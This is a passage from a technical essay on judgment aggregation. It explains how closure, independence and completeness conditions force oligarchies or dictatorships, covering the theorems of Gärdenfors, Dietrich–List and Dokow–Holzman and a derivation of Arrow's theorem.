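5. Together, y∨x and ¬y∨x entail x, because y and ¬y cannot both be true. By deductive closure, the group accepts x.
6. Nobody's opinion on x or ¬x has changed since step 1, so the group accepted x there as well.

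In a court of three where judges 1 and 2 form one winning coalition and judges 1 and 3 another, the votes after step 2 might look like this:

| | x | y | y∨x | ¬y∨x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Judge 2 | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Judge 3 | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The court accepts both disjunctions, so it must also accept x, which only judge 1 believes. Judge 1 alone can therefore make the court accept any proposition. Under majority voting, judges 2 and 3 also form a winning coalition, so the same argument gives each of them this power. Applying the argument again to judge 1 alone and judge 2 alone makes the empty coalition win, so the court would have to accept every proposition, even if no judge believed it.

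The proof needs y to be independent of x because otherwise step 2 could disturb the votes on x. If y entailed x, members who came to accept y would have to accept x as well. This is why Gärdenfors needs an infinite agenda. If the agenda contains only what one can build from p and q, then p∧q settles the truth of everything else on it, so no proposition is independent of p∧q. Gärdenfors shows that the independence requirement amounts to requiring that every consistent proposition follow from a stronger consistent one. He reads this as an idealization of a society's freedom to keep introducing new arguments. That is a reasonable picture of public debate, but courts and committees work through short lists of questions, so the theorem as Gärdenfors proved it does not apply to them.

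### Inference rules and winning coalitions

The same reasoning works on the court's small agenda if the rule is systematic, meaning that the same coalitions win for every proposition. A coalition C wins if the group accepts a proposition when the members of C, and nobody else, accept it. Herzberg (2009), in *Judgment Aggregators and Boolean Algebra Homomorphisms*, derives each property of the winning coalitions from a simple inference.

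Closure under the inference from p∧q to p, which has a single premise, requires every coalition that contains a winning coalition to win as well. Suppose that C wins and that D is a larger coalition containing C. Suppose also that the members of C accept both p and q, the rest of D accept p but not q, and everyone else accepts q but not p. Exactly the members of C support p∧q, so the group accepts it. By closure the group also accepts p, which exactly the members of D support, so D wins.

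For the inference from p and q to p∧q, suppose that C and D both win, and let the members vote as follows.

| Members | p | q | p∧q |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both C and D | accept | accept | accept |
| In C but not D | accept | reject | reject |
| Outside C | reject | accept | reject |

The supporters of p are exactly the members of C, so the group accepts p. The supporters of q include all of D, so the group also accepts q, because we have just proved that any coalition containing a winning coalition wins. By closure, the group must then accept p∧q, whose supporters are exactly the members of C∩D. Closure under inference from two premises therefore requires the intersection of two winning coalitions to win.

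The two remaining requirements come from the sequents for consistency and completeness. When every member has a complete and consistent judgment set, the supporters of ¬p are the members who do not support p. The complement of a coalition is the set of members outside it.

| Logical principle | What it requires of the winning coalitions |
|---|---|
| p∧q ⊢ p | If C wins, every larger coalition containing C wins |
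| p, q ⊢ p∧q | If C and D win, C∩D wins |
| p, ¬p ⊢ | C and its complement never both win |
| ⊢ p, ¬p | C or its complement always wins |

Given the first two rows, consistency requires only that the empty coalition loses. If C and its complement both won, so would their intersection, which is empty. Conversely, if the empty coalition won, every coalition would.

The correspondence also holds in the other direction. Suppose the winning coalitions meet the first two requirements, and the group accepts finitely many premises that together entail φ. Each premise has a winning coalition of supporters. Intersecting these coalitions one at a time leaves a winning coalition whose members accept every premise and therefore φ. The supporters of φ include this coalition, so the group accepts φ. Closure under the two simple inferences in the table is thus enough for closure under all the others.

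Such a family of coalitions is called a filter if it contains the whole group but not the empty coalition, and if enlarging a coalition in the family or intersecting two of them always gives another coalition in the family. It is an ultrafilter if it also contains, for every coalition, either that coalition or its complement. On the court's agenda, a systematic rule that satisfies unanimity gives a filter if its results are consistent and deductively closed, and an ultrafilter if they are also complete. Coalitions in a filter correspond to propositions in a consistent, deductively closed judgment set, and an ultrafilter corresponds to a judgment set that is also complete.

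Peter Fishburn used ultrafilters to study preferences in infinite groups as early as 1970, and other economists soon used filters to describe oligarchies. Herzberg's explanation for the success of this method, which he says people often treated as a mathematical coincidence, is that voting translates logic into the algebra of sets. The supporters of p∧q are the intersection of the supporters of p and the supporters of q, those of p∨q are their union, and those of ¬p are the complement of the supporters of p. A rule that sorts coalitions into winners and losers can respect logic among propositions only if it respects the corresponding set operations among coalitions.

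Unlike "p and q", the court can accept "p or q" without accepting either part. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are the oligarchs, so the court accepts exactly the propositions that both accept. If judge 1 accepts p but not q, and judge 2 accepts q but not p, both still accept p∨q, so the court accepts p∨q but neither p nor q. This is consistent, just as a person can know that one of two suspects is guilty without knowing which. It is impossible if the group's judgments must be complete, because the group would then have to accept ¬p and ¬q, which contradict p∨q.

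Majority voting in an odd-sized group meets three of the four requirements in the table. Adding members to a majority leaves it a majority, so majority voting preserves every inference from a single premise. A set of voters and its complement are never both majorities, and one of them always is. Majority voting fails the remaining requirement because the intersection of two majorities may not be a majority. Among three judges, judges 1 and 2 are a majority, and so are judges 1 and 3, but judge 1 alone is not.

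A higher quota does not cure this. A court of nine that requires seven votes never contradicts itself on the usual agenda, by Dietrich and List's bound from the previous section. Its judgments can still fail to be closed:

| | p | q | p∧q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five judges | accept | accept | accept |
| Two judges | accept | reject | reject |
| Two judges | reject | accept | reject |
| Votes in favour | 7 | 7 | 5 |

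The court finds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but it has no view on whether both are true. If accepting a proposition takes m votes out of n, two winning coalitions may share as few as 2m − n members. For this overlap always to be large enough to win, 2m − n must be at least m, so m must equal n. Deductive closure therefore requires all nine of the court's votes, whereas seven are enough for consistency.

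### Oligarchs, unanimity and dictators

In a finite group, every filter has a smallest member. There are only finitely many winning coalitions, so their intersection J also wins, and every winning coalition contains it. J isn't empty, because the empty coalition loses. The group therefore accepts a proposition exactly when everyone in J accepts it.

For the three judges' votes on the contract, the possible oligarchies give these results:

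| Oligarchs | The court accepts |
|---|---|
| Judge 1 | p, q, p∧q |
| Judges 1 and 2 | p |
| Judges 1 and 3 | q |
| Judges 2 and 3 | ¬(p∧q) |
| All three | nothing |

If the rule treats all members alike, J must be the whole group. Otherwise, a member of J could exchange judgment sets with someone outside it, and the coalition with those two people swapped would also have to win, although it would not contain all of J. Equal treatment thus leaves only the unanimity rule, under which every member has a veto.

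If the group must again answer every question, the oligarchy J can have only one member. Suppose it contained both judge 1 and judge 2. By completeness, either judge 1 alone or the coalition of everybody else would win. But neither of these contains both judges, so neither can win. The single member of J is therefore a dictator, whose judgments on everything become the group's. So the dictatorship theorems that Gärdenfors criticized for assuming completeness, such as one by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees, are closely related to his own. If the group may stay silent, the dictator is replaced by a committee in which each member can block the others. This is true whether or not individuals may abstain, since Gärdenfors's proof also works if each of them has a view on everything.

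### Infinite groups

The last argument fails in an infinite group, where the intersection of all the winning coalitions need not win. In an example Gärdenfors mentions in a footnote, the group accepts whatever all but finitely many of its members accept. Any two winning coalitions together leave out only finitely many people, so their intersection also wins, and the group's judgments are logically closed. But there are no oligarchs, because any winning coalition can lose a member and still win. The rule also treats everybody alike, so it is a counterexample to Gärdenfors's unrestricted claim that equal treatment leaves only the whole group as a winning coalition. That result requires a finite group.

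The rule is closed only under inferences with finitely many premises. Suppose that member 1 rejects only p₁, member 2 rejects only p₂, and so on without end. The group accepts all of these propositions, although no member accepts them all. In propositional logic this cannot produce a contradiction, because a proof uses only finitely many premises. For any finite selection of these propositions, infinitely many members accept every one. In logics where some conclusions depend on infinitely many premises, the group could contradict itself.

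An infinite group can avoid dictatorship even when its collective judgments must be complete. Herzberg (2008), in *Judgment aggregation functions and ultraproducts*, shows that for agendas built from at least two independent propositions, the rules with complete and consistent results correspond one-to-one with the ultrafilters on the group. Some ultrafilters on an infinite set contain no smallest coalition, and each of these gives a rule without a dictator. Such rules are of little practical use. Stanisław Ulam and Alfred Tarski proved that these ultrafilters exist by using the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without saying how to construct them. The resulting rules also cannot treat everyone alike. If the group is divided into two equally large halves, one half must win. Equal treatment would require the other half to win too if they exchanged judgment sets, but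 any two winning coalitions must have a member in common. Dietrich and Mongin (2007), in *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, observe that whether the negative results hold in infinite populations depends on how far one revises the definition of an acceptable rule.

### The theorems of Dietrich and List

For finite groups, Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, obtained the oligarchies without an infinite agenda. Their theorems use three conditions on the agenda, which for finite agendas take this form:

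- **No median property.** Some minimally inconsistent set has at least three members.
- **Even negation.** Some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent if one replaces an even number of its members by their negations. From {p, q, ¬(p∧q)}, for instance, one gets the consistent set {¬p, ¬q, ¬(p∧q)} by negating p and q.
- **Path-connectedness.** A chain of inferences, each of which may use other propositions on the agenda as extra premises, leads from any proposition to any other (leaving aside logical truths and contradictions).

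Both theorems concern rules that give a result for every profile of consistent and complete judgment sets, and that adopt any judgment set on which all members agree. By Theorem 1, if an agenda lacks the median property and satisfies even negation, the oligarchies are the only systematic rules with deductively closed results. By Theorem 2, if an agenda is path-connected and satisfies even negation, they are the only such rules even among all independent rules. Both theorems hold without even negation if the rule is monotonic.

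The agenda conditions supply the inferences that the argument about coalitions needs. If an agenda lacks the median property, some inference on it needs two premises and can replace the step from p and q to p∧q. Even negation gives the result about larger coalitions. Path-connectedness ensures that a coalition that wins on one proposition also wins on the next in the chain, so an independent rule is systematic.

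Dietrich and List also prove that, in groups of at least three, each agenda condition is necessary. If it fails, some rule that is not an oligarchy meets all the other requirements. Some of these rules are strange. For example, the agenda containing p, q, p↔q and their negations fails the even-negation condition, because negating any two members of one of its minimally inconsistent sets of three produces another inconsistent set. Suppose a group of three accepts a proposition exactly when all members accept it or only member 3 does. The group's judgments are then always consistent and closed. Yet if only member 3 accepts p and member 1 then accepts it too, the group stops accepting p. Requiring monotonicity is a sensible way to exclude such a rule.

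Dietrich and List improve considerably on Gärdenfors's theorem. They assume only the weakest agenda conditions under which the conclusion is true, and they derive the consistency of the group's judgments from the other conditions instead of assuming it. Their conclusion is also stronger. Gärdenfors had shown that the group accepts whatever the oligarchs all accept, which leaves open whether it might accept other things as well. Dietrich and List call this a weak oligarchy and show that the conditions permit only strong ones, where the group accepts exactly what the oligarchs all accept. Further versions of both theorems allow for abstention and use Gärdenfors's weaker form of independence.

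The court's agenda meets the conditions of Theorem 1, so a systematic rule with closed results must be an oligarchy. But the agenda isn't path-connected, because no chain of inferences leads from ¬p to p, so Theorem 2 does not apply. The court can therefore use the independent rule from the previous section that requires all votes for p, q and p∧q but only one vote for each of their negations. Dietrich and List classify this rule as an oligarchy with a default, since the court answers "no" whenever the oligarchs disagree.

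This exception does not apply to preferences, because with three or more options the agenda of pairwise comparisons is path-connected and satisfies even negation. A group that judges each pair separately and accepts a≻c whenever it accepts a≻b and b≻c must therefore follow a set of oligarchs. If Ann and Bob from the first section are the oligarchs, the group holds that a is better than b but has no view on how c compares with either. The philosopher Allan Gibbard had proved a closely related theorem about preferences in 1969.

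In Dietrich and List's other application, the members of a population judge which of them belong to a social group, assuming that at least one does and at least one doesn't. If the population has decided that everyone except Carol is outside the group, closure requires it to accept that Carol belongs. With three or more people, this assumption is enough for Theorem 2 to apply, so again only oligarchies remain. If the group may be empty, other rules become possible, including an oligarchy that treats people as non-members unless all the oligarchs agree that they belong.

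Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman, mathematicians at the Technion, independently reached much the same result and presented it at the same workshop at Yale in September 2006. In their model, each person answers yes or no to several related questions, and a list specifies which combinations of answers are possible. Their paper *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions* (2010) shows that certain conditions on this list lead to dictatorship when everyone must answer, and that the same conditions lead to oligarchy when abstentions are allowed. Both Arrow's theorem and Gibbard's follow from this result.

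Letting the members report degrees of confidence doesn't help much either. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) studies rules that turn the members' probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs for the group. Path-connectedness and even negation are again necessary and sufficient for its oligarchy theorem.

### Is unanimity good enough?

Gärdenfors concludes that the unanimity rule is the only acceptable one, since an oligarchy is fully democratic only if it includes everybody. The rule works well for some purposes, such as publishing what all the members of a scientific panel believe. The panel can be sure that the resulting statement is consistent, closed and fair to each member. If the statement is short, that is useful information about the state of the field.

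The rule is much less attractive as a way of making decisions. It leaves the original court without any judgment, and larger groups fare worse because a single dissenter is enough to block a judgment, whatever the group's size. If each judge independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting p, a court of three agrees on p about 73 per cent of the time, and a court of nine only about 39 per cent.

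Gärdenfors considers the hope that discussion will remove the disagreement. Jon Elster, a political theorist, wrote in 1986 that rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences, in which case no voting rule would be needed. John Dryzek and Christian List are more cautious, and use the theorems of social choice to identify what discussion has to achieve. Unanimity is a very high target. In the previous section, majority voting worked well for five judges who disagreed about everything except p∧q, because their opinions were aligned. Discussion that only aligns opinions in this way is enough for majority voting, but under the unanimity rule that court would still have no judgment on either p or q.

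Leaving a question undecided can also favor one side. If a court accepts neither "liable" nor "not liable", it still has to end the case, and in practice the claimant gets nothing. One could make this explicit by giving each question a default answer that stands unless everyone rejects it. On the court's agenda, "no" works as a default for every unnegated proposition. With preferences, though, defaults can bring the contradictions back. Suppose the default ranking is a over b over c, and two voters rank the options as follows.

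| | a≻b | b≻c | a≻c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter (c, a, b) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Second voter (b, c, a) | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Result with defaults | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The voters disagree about the first two pairs, so the defaults a≻b and b≻c stand. They agree that c is better than a, which overrides the default a≻c. The result is a cycle, even though both voters and the default ranking are consistent.

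In a court of three, majority voting seldom breaks the inference from p and q to p∧q, so the group could perhaps tolerate these failures of closure. They become more common as the court grows. If each judge accepts each of p and q with probability one half, and all these judgments are independent, a very large court accepts both in about a quarter of cases. It then almost always rejects p∧q, because only about a quarter of the judges accept it.

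*AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) considers rules that always answer yes or no and use the same method for p, q and p∧q. It shows that if such a rule respects the conjunction on nearly all profiles, it either gives nearly the same results as an oligarchy with "no" as its default or nearly always gives the same answer regardless of the votes. *Classification aggregation* (2026) notes that an earlier theorem of this kind, by Ilan Nehama, had error bounds that depended on the number of voters, while the later bounds do not. Even in a large electorate, therefore, accepting a small rate of error does not allow substantially different rules.

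Dietrich and List conclude that giving up completeness "does not lead very far", which is right for groups that have to act. They suggest relaxing deductive closure or, preferably, independence. The case for keeping closure is that a court that finds both a contract and a breach should also find liability. Independence is easier to give up, because a judgment on p∧q can reasonably depend on what the members think of p and of q.

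The premise-based procedure gives up independence for the conclusion but keeps it for the premises, and Dietrich and Mongin examined when this compromise works. It works for the court, whose two premises are logically independent. But if some minimally inconsistent set contains three or more premises, majority voting on the premises can overrule a unanimous group, as it did with the workers who all rejected the pay sacrifice. (Groups of two and four are again exceptions.) Dietrich and Mongin also proved a general theorem for premises that are more closely connected, either directly or through other propositions on the agenda. In a finite group of at least three, if the rule decides each premise independently, respects unanimity on the whole agenda and gives consistent and closed results, then an oligarchy decides the premises. If the results must also be complete, one member decides all the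 premises.

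## Arrow's theorem as a result about propositions (2007–2010)

The propositions on the court's agenda are connected by "and", whereas preferences are connected by transitivity, which propositional logic does not supply because it treats a≻b, b≻c and a≻c as three unrelated atomic propositions. A theorem that covers both needs a wider notion of logic. Dietrich (2004) provided one in *A generalised model of judgment aggregation*, and Dietrich and List then used it in a joint article to derive Arrow's theorem about preferences from a theorem about judgments. Both articles appeared in print in 2007.

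### What counts as a logic

In Dietrich's model, a logic is a set of propositions, containing the negation of each of its members, together with an entailment relation ⊢ between sets of propositions and single propositions. The relation may come from truth tables, from rules of proof or from anything else. A set is inconsistent if it entails both p and ¬p for some p. Dietrich then lists four conditions:

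- Self-entailment: p ⊢ p for every p.
- Monotonicity: if a set entails p, so does every larger set.
- Completability: the empty set is consistent, and one can extend every consistent set to a consistent set that contains p or ¬p for every p in the language.
- Non-paraconsistency: if adding ¬p to a set makes it inconsistent, the set entails p.

Monotonicity in this sense is another name for weakening and is unrelated to the monotonicity of voting rules. Together with self-entailment, it makes every set that contains both p and ¬p inconsistent. It also means that accepting more propositions never removes an inconsistency, so a majority that has accepted p, q and ¬(p∧q) remains inconsistent whatever else it accepts. Many of the proofs construct profiles by giving a member a few chosen judgments and then filling in the rest of the agenda. Completability guarantees that there is a consistent way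 to do so.

Theorems about consistent and complete judgment sets need only these three conditions, because such theorems depend only on which sets are inconsistent. Non-paraconsistency lets one recover entailment from inconsistency, so it matters for theorems about deductive closure. Without it, a group could answer every question, accept everything on the agenda that follows from its answers, never accept a proposition along with its negation, and still be inconsistent, because its judgments would entail a contradiction about something outside the agenda. Dietrich thinks this may sometimes be the best a group can do if it has to answer every question. For infinite agendas, some proofs also need compactness, the condition that whatever follows from a set of premises follows from finitely many of them.

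Classical propositional and predicate logic meet all these conditions. So do many modal logics, which can express statements such as "it is desirable that p", and some fuzzy logics, in which truth comes in degrees. Mongin advises checking non-classical logics one by one, since some fail a condition. For example, most logics of common knowledge are not compact. Intuitionistic logic fails non-paraconsistency, because in it ¬¬p does not entail p. Linear and relevant logics restrict weakening, and *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (Porello 2017) investigates whether the impossibility theorems still apply to such weaker systems.

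The model also has a simple way of handling constraints that are not up for a vote. If Z is a set of constraints, one can define a new entailment relation by

A ⊢_Z p exactly when A∪Z ⊢ p.

For instance, if the judges are bound by the doctrine r↔(p∧q), we put it in Z. The set {p, q, ¬r} is then inconsistent by itself, and nobody has to vote on the doctrine.

### Conditional entailment

Although p does not entail p∧q, a court that has already accepted q must accept p∧q once it accepts p. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, use inferences of this kind to describe how tightly an agenda is connected. A proposition φ conditionally entails ψ, written φ ⊢* ψ, if there is a set Y of propositions on the agenda such that

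- Y and φ together entail ψ, and
- Y is consistent with φ and also with ¬ψ.

The set Y of extra premises may be empty. The second requirement excludes trivial cases. If Y contradicted φ, the two together would entail every proposition, and if Y entailed ψ by itself, φ would be unnecessary. Path-connectedness, from the previous section, requires a chain of such entailments from each proposition to every other.

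The court's agenda of p, q, p∧q and their negations has these conditional entailments, plus the same ones with p and q exchanged:

| From | To | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| p | p∧q | q |
| p∧q | p | none |
| p | ¬q | ¬(p∧q) |
| ¬p | ¬(p∧q) | none |
| ¬(p∧q) | ¬p | q |

Chains connect p, q and p∧q with one another, and likewise the three negations. A chain also leads from p to ¬q, but none leads from a negation to p, q or p∧q, so the court's agenda is not path-connected. A step from ¬p to p∧q, for example, would need a minimally inconsistent set that contains both ¬p and ¬(p∧q), and no minimally inconsistent set on this agenda has two negated members.

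This changes if the judges also vote on the doctrine. Let the agenda contain p, q, r and d, where r is "the defendant is liable" and d is the doctrine r↔(p∧q). A chain now leads from ¬p to p:

- ¬p ⊢* d, given ¬r, because the doctrine is true if there is neither a contract nor liability;
- d ⊢* r, given p and q;
- r ⊢* p, given d.

Mongin shows that this whole agenda is path-connected, but that it no longer is if the doctrine becomes part of the logic. Whether the dictatorship theorem below applies to the court therefore depends on whether the legal doctrine is treated as a premise or as a rule of inference.

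The theorem's other condition, also from the previous section, is even negation, which requires that some minimally inconsistent set become consistent when an even number of its propositions are negated. The court's agenda meets this condition, but the agenda of p, q and p↔q does not, although it is path-connected. On that agenda, a group of three can accept whatever an odd number of its members accept. If 1 stands for "true", 0 stands for "false", and 1 + 1 counts as 0, then the value of p↔q is 1 + p + q. Adding the three members' values for p↔q gives 3 plus the sums of their values for p and q. Since 3 counts as 1, the group's values satisfy the same equation as each member's, so its judgments are consistent.

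This rule is systematic, treats all members alike, respects unanimity and always gives consistent and complete results. But like the previous section's rule for this agenda, it is not monotonic. Dietrich uses the example, which comes from Dokow and Holzman, to show that the impossibility theorems need a condition of this sort.

### The dictatorship theorem

Dietrich and List proved that if an agenda is path-connected and satisfies even negation, dictatorships are the only aggregation rules that

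- give a result for every profile of consistent and complete judgment sets,
- satisfy independence and unanimity, and
- always give consistent and complete judgment sets.

Dokow and Holzman proved this independently, along with a converse for finite agendas. In a group of at least three, if either agenda condition fails, some rule that is not a dictatorship meets all the requirements. Both pairs built on a theorem that Nehring and Puppe had proved in 2002 for monotonic rules. Mongin calls the combined result the "canonical theorem" of the field, and sets out how the conditions on the rule trade off against the conditions on the agenda. For groups of at least three:

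| Besides unanimity, the rule must satisfy | Only dictatorships remain exactly when the agenda |
|---|---|
| independence | is path-connected and satisfies even negation |
| independence and monotonicity | is path-connected |
| systematicity | lacks the median property and satisfies even negation |
| systematicity and monotonicity | lacks the median property |

The last row extends Nehring and Puppe's result about majority voting. On every agenda where majority voting can produce contradictions, every other systematic and monotonic rule that respects unanimity fails too, except dictatorship.

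A coalition C wins for φ if the group accepts φ when exactly the members of C accept it. The proof for independent rules shows that if C wins for φ, and φ ⊢* ψ with extra premises Y, then C also wins for ψ. C therefore wins for every proposition on a path from φ.

1. Let every member of C accept φ, ψ and everything in Y. This is consistent, because Y is consistent with φ, and together they entail ψ.
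2. Let everybody else accept ¬φ, ¬ψ and everything in Y. This is consistent too, because Y is consistent with ¬ψ, and together they rule out φ.
3. The group accepts everything in Y by unanimity, and it accepts φ because C wins for φ.
4. Since the group's judgments are consistent and complete, it must also accept ψ.
5. Exactly the members of C accept ψ, so by independence C wins for ψ in every profile.

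If the agenda is path-connected, repeating these steps takes C from any proposition to any other. The same coalitions therefore win for all propositions, and the independent rule turns out to be systematic. By the argument about winning coalitions in the previous section, a finite group with complete judgments then has a dictator. (That argument needs an inference with two premises, and a path-connected agenda always has one. Otherwise every step on the path from φ to ¬φ would be an ordinary entailment, so φ would entail its own negation.)

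On the court's agenda, a coalition's power carries over in only one direction. A coalition that can get p accepted can also get ¬q accepted, but the reverse need not hold. The rule from the earlier sections fits this pattern, since it requires three votes to accept p, q or p∧q but only one to accept any of their negations.

### Deriving Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn group members' rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. In a finite group, such a rule is a dictatorship if it works for every combination of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options based only on how the members rank those two.

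Dietrich and List derive the version for strict rankings, in which nobody is indifferent between two options. They start from ordinary predicate logic and add three axioms to the entailment relation:

- asymmetry: if x≻y, then not y≻x;
- transitivity: if x≻y and y≻z, then x≻z;
- connectedness: if x and y are different options, then x≻y or y≻x.

The agenda contains x≻y and its negation for each pair of different options, so the consistent and complete judgment sets are again the rankings. Arrow's condition on pairs of options becomes independence, and his condition on unanimous preferences becomes unanimity. The two agenda conditions still need to be checked.

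The even-negation condition is easy to verify. The cycle {a≻b, b≻c, c≻a} is minimally inconsistent, and negating its first two members gives {b≻a, c≻b, c≻a}, which is consistent because it is the ranking c≻b≻a.

For path-connectedness with three options, one loop passes through all six propositions:

| From | Extra premise | To |
|---|---|---|
| a≻b | b≻c | a≻c |
| a≻c | b≻a | b≻c |
| b≻c | c≻a | b≻a |
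| b≻a | c≻b | c≻a |
| c≻a | a≻b | c≻b |
| c≻b | a≻c | a≻b |

Each step uses transitivity to replace one letter. The same method works with more than three options. With only two options, there is no third letter to substitute, and majority voting is consistent.

To see what the first step means for a group, suppose Ann alone can make the group accept a≻b, even if Bob and Chloé reject it, and the three vote as follows.

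| | a≻b | b≻c | a≻c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (a, b, c) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Bob (b, c, a) | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Chloé (b, c, a) | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Group | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The group accepts a≻b because Ann does, and b≻c because everyone does, so it must accept a≻c. By independence, Ann alone can therefore make the group accept a≻c in any profile. Four more similar steps give her the same power over every pair. Both agenda conditions hold, so the dictatorship theorem applies and Arrow's theorem follows.

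Respect for unanimity is essential here. Reversing a ranking gives another ranking, so a group could always adopt the reverse of Ann's preferences without contradicting itself. Dietrich and List call this an inverse dictatorship. The court could not do the same with judge 3, because reversing {¬p, q, ¬(p∧q)} gives {p, ¬q, p∧q}, which is inconsistent.

### Is judgment aggregation a reinvention?

The derivation shows that Arrow's theorem depends only on the pattern of entailments that the ordering axioms create, not on anything peculiar to preferences. The propositions before the court that votes on its own doctrine have a pattern of entailments with the same two properties.

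For weak preferences, which allow indifference, the derived theorem is weaker than Arrow's because it assumes more. The basic proposition is then "x is at least as good as y". Independence now means that the group's judgment on this proposition cannot depend on whether a member strictly prefers x or is indifferent, whereas Arrow's condition allows it to. Unanimity is also stronger, since it applies to shared indifference as well as to shared strict preference. Mongin credits Dokow and Holzman with closing this gap in 2010.

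Judgment aggregation still does not cover some other parts of social choice theory. Dietrich notes that welfare economics often starts from measures of how well off each person is, which contain more information than a list of accepted comparisons. The theorem also does not automatically extend to other relations. If the group must produce a partial ordering, which may leave some options unranked against each other, the agenda may not be path-connected, and Dietrich and List have to assume systematicity.

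Dietrich shows that, at least for systematic rules, the impossibility arises with only two options if the group also votes on the axioms, whereas with fixed axioms it starts at three. If the agenda includes the axiom that any two options are comparable, then that axiom, "a is not at least as good as b" and "b is not at least as good as a" form a minimally inconsistent set of three, and the only systematic rules left are dictatorships.

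Some people had asked Dietrich and List whether judgment aggregation was just a special case of Arrow's theory or, as the two put it, "a reinvention of the wheel". They reply that preference aggregation is instead a special case of judgment aggregation. Translating judgments into preferences would require treating whole judgment sets as the options. A judge on the original court would then submit one of the 24 possible rankings of the four consistent judgment sets, instead of choosing one of the four. The translation would also hide the logical structure inside each set. Dietrich and List suspect that a useful translation would be hard to construct, but they leave open whether one exists.

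Their reply is convincing about Arrow's own framework but less so about social choice theory as a whole. In 1975 the economist Robert Wilson published a general model of groups answering related yes-or-no questions, and Dokow and Holzman proved their version of the theorem in that model. The newer contribution is the exact description of the agendas that lead to dictatorship. Logic also preserves some distinctions that Wilson's model loses. Mongin's example is a pair of agendas, one containing a and a∨b and the other containing a∧b and a→b. Both allow the same three combinations of answers (yes and yes, no and yes, no and no), so they are identical in Wilson's model.

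### Changing the logic

Since the theorem depends on which sets are inconsistent, a different logic can remove the impossibility. In *The possibility of judgment aggregation on agendas with subjunctive implications*, Dietrich (2010) argues that some impossibilities result from a poor translation of "if". In his example, a central bank's board judges three propositions: growth will pick up (a), inflation will pick up (b), and inflation will pick up if growth does (a→b).

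In classical logic, a→b is the material conditional, which is false only when a is true and b is false. A board member who denies that growth would bring inflation must then believe that growth will pick up and inflation will not, which hardly anybody means. On the subjunctive reading, a→b is true if, among situations similar to the actual one, b is true in every one where a is true. Somebody can then deny a→b and hold any views on a and b.

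The two readings give different minimally inconsistent sets, apart from the pairs of a proposition and its negation:

| Reading of a→b | Minimally inconsistent sets |
|---|---|
| Subjunctive | {a, a→b, ¬b} |
| Material | {a, a→b, ¬b}, {b, ¬(a→b)}, {¬a, ¬(a→b)} |

Now let each proposition have its own quota, as in the earlier section on majorities, with n members in the group. The set that both readings share gives the condition

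m(b) ≤ m(a) + m(a→b) − n.

On the subjunctive reading, consistency requires nothing more. The material reading adds a condition for each of its two other sets, which leaves only the rule from the earlier government and weapons example. Under that rule, the board would need a unanimous vote to predict growth but only one vote to predict inflation.

A board of nine that uses the subjunctive reading has better choices. It can require seven votes for a, seven for a→b and five for b. If a and a→b both pass, at least five members accept both, so b passes as well. Consider this profile:

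| | a | a→b | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | accept | accept | accept |
| Three members | accept | reject | reject |
| Three members | reject | accept | reject |
| Votes in favour | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Quota | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Simple majority voting would accept a and a→b but reject b. With these quotas, the board rejects all three propositions, which is consistent if a→b is read as a subjunctive conditional but contradictory if it is read as a material conditional, because ¬a then entails a→b. The dictatorship theorem remains true, but it doesn't apply to this agenda because no path leads from ¬a to any other proposition.

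The material and subjunctive readings differ more for longer arguments. If the agenda contains both a→b and b→c, no quota rule is consistent on the material reading, because b would need unanimity as a premise and a single vote as a conclusion. On the subjunctive reading, quotas can stay the same or fall along the chain. In one of Dietrich's examples, a group of ten requires eight votes for each conditional, eight for the first propositions in a chain, six for the next and four for the last.

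That is consistent, but the group may assert something that six of its ten members reject. An odd-sized group can avoid this by deciding a, b and c by simple majority and requiring unanimity for the conditionals, though it will then rarely accept any link between them. Dietrich's proposal is an improvement for groups that argue about causes and evidence. It doesn't help with p∧q or with preferences, whose logical connections don't involve "if".

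Moving to another logic doesn't always weaken the connections. Nagai and Ono's *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) derives dictatorship from a single proposition p and the operator □ ("necessarily"). In modal logic, □p is true in a world if p is true in every world accessible from it. In a simple case of the theorem, the members judge □p, □□p and so on from a starting world that has access to worlds 0 and 1. Worlds 0, 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, each with access only to the next.

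| Judgment | Means that p is true in worlds |
|---|---|
| □p | 0 and 1 |
| □□p | 1 and 2 |
| □□□p | 2 and 3 |
| □□□□p | 3 and 0 |

Together, □p and □□□p entail □□p, though neither does so alone. A chain of similar inferences leads back to the starting proposition, and a coalition that is winning for one proposition in the chain is also winning for the next.

Besides independence, Nagai and Ono require the group to treat acceptance and rejection symmetrically, so that a coalition that can get □p accepted can also get ¬□p accepted. Without this requirement, a group could accept a proposition in the table only if every member accepts it, and otherwise accept its negation. Its judgments would always be complete, and they would always be consistent because, as on the court's agenda, no minimally inconsistent set contains two negated propositions.

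Mongin considers monotonicity the model's most restrictive condition on logics, because people also make judgments by induction. The condition excludes nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. Someone who has seen only black ravens may conclude that all ravens are black, then withdraw the conclusion on seeing a white one. Courts reason similarly when they presume that a signed contract is valid until somebody produces evidence of forgery.

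Typical impossibility theorems nevertheless extend to a large class of these logics. In this class, adding a premise can cancel a conclusion only if the premise did not already follow from the others. An inconsistent set still entails everything, so any premise added to it already follows from it. The addition therefore cancels nothing, and the set stays inconsistent. No further evidence can make p, q and ¬(p∧q) consistent, even though evidence of forgery can overturn the presumption that the contract is valid. If consistent sets can also be extended to complete consistent ones, as in Dietrich's model, the proofs of dictatorship still work, because they depend only on which sets are inconsistent.

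## Drawing conclusions from an inconsistent majority (2002 to the present)

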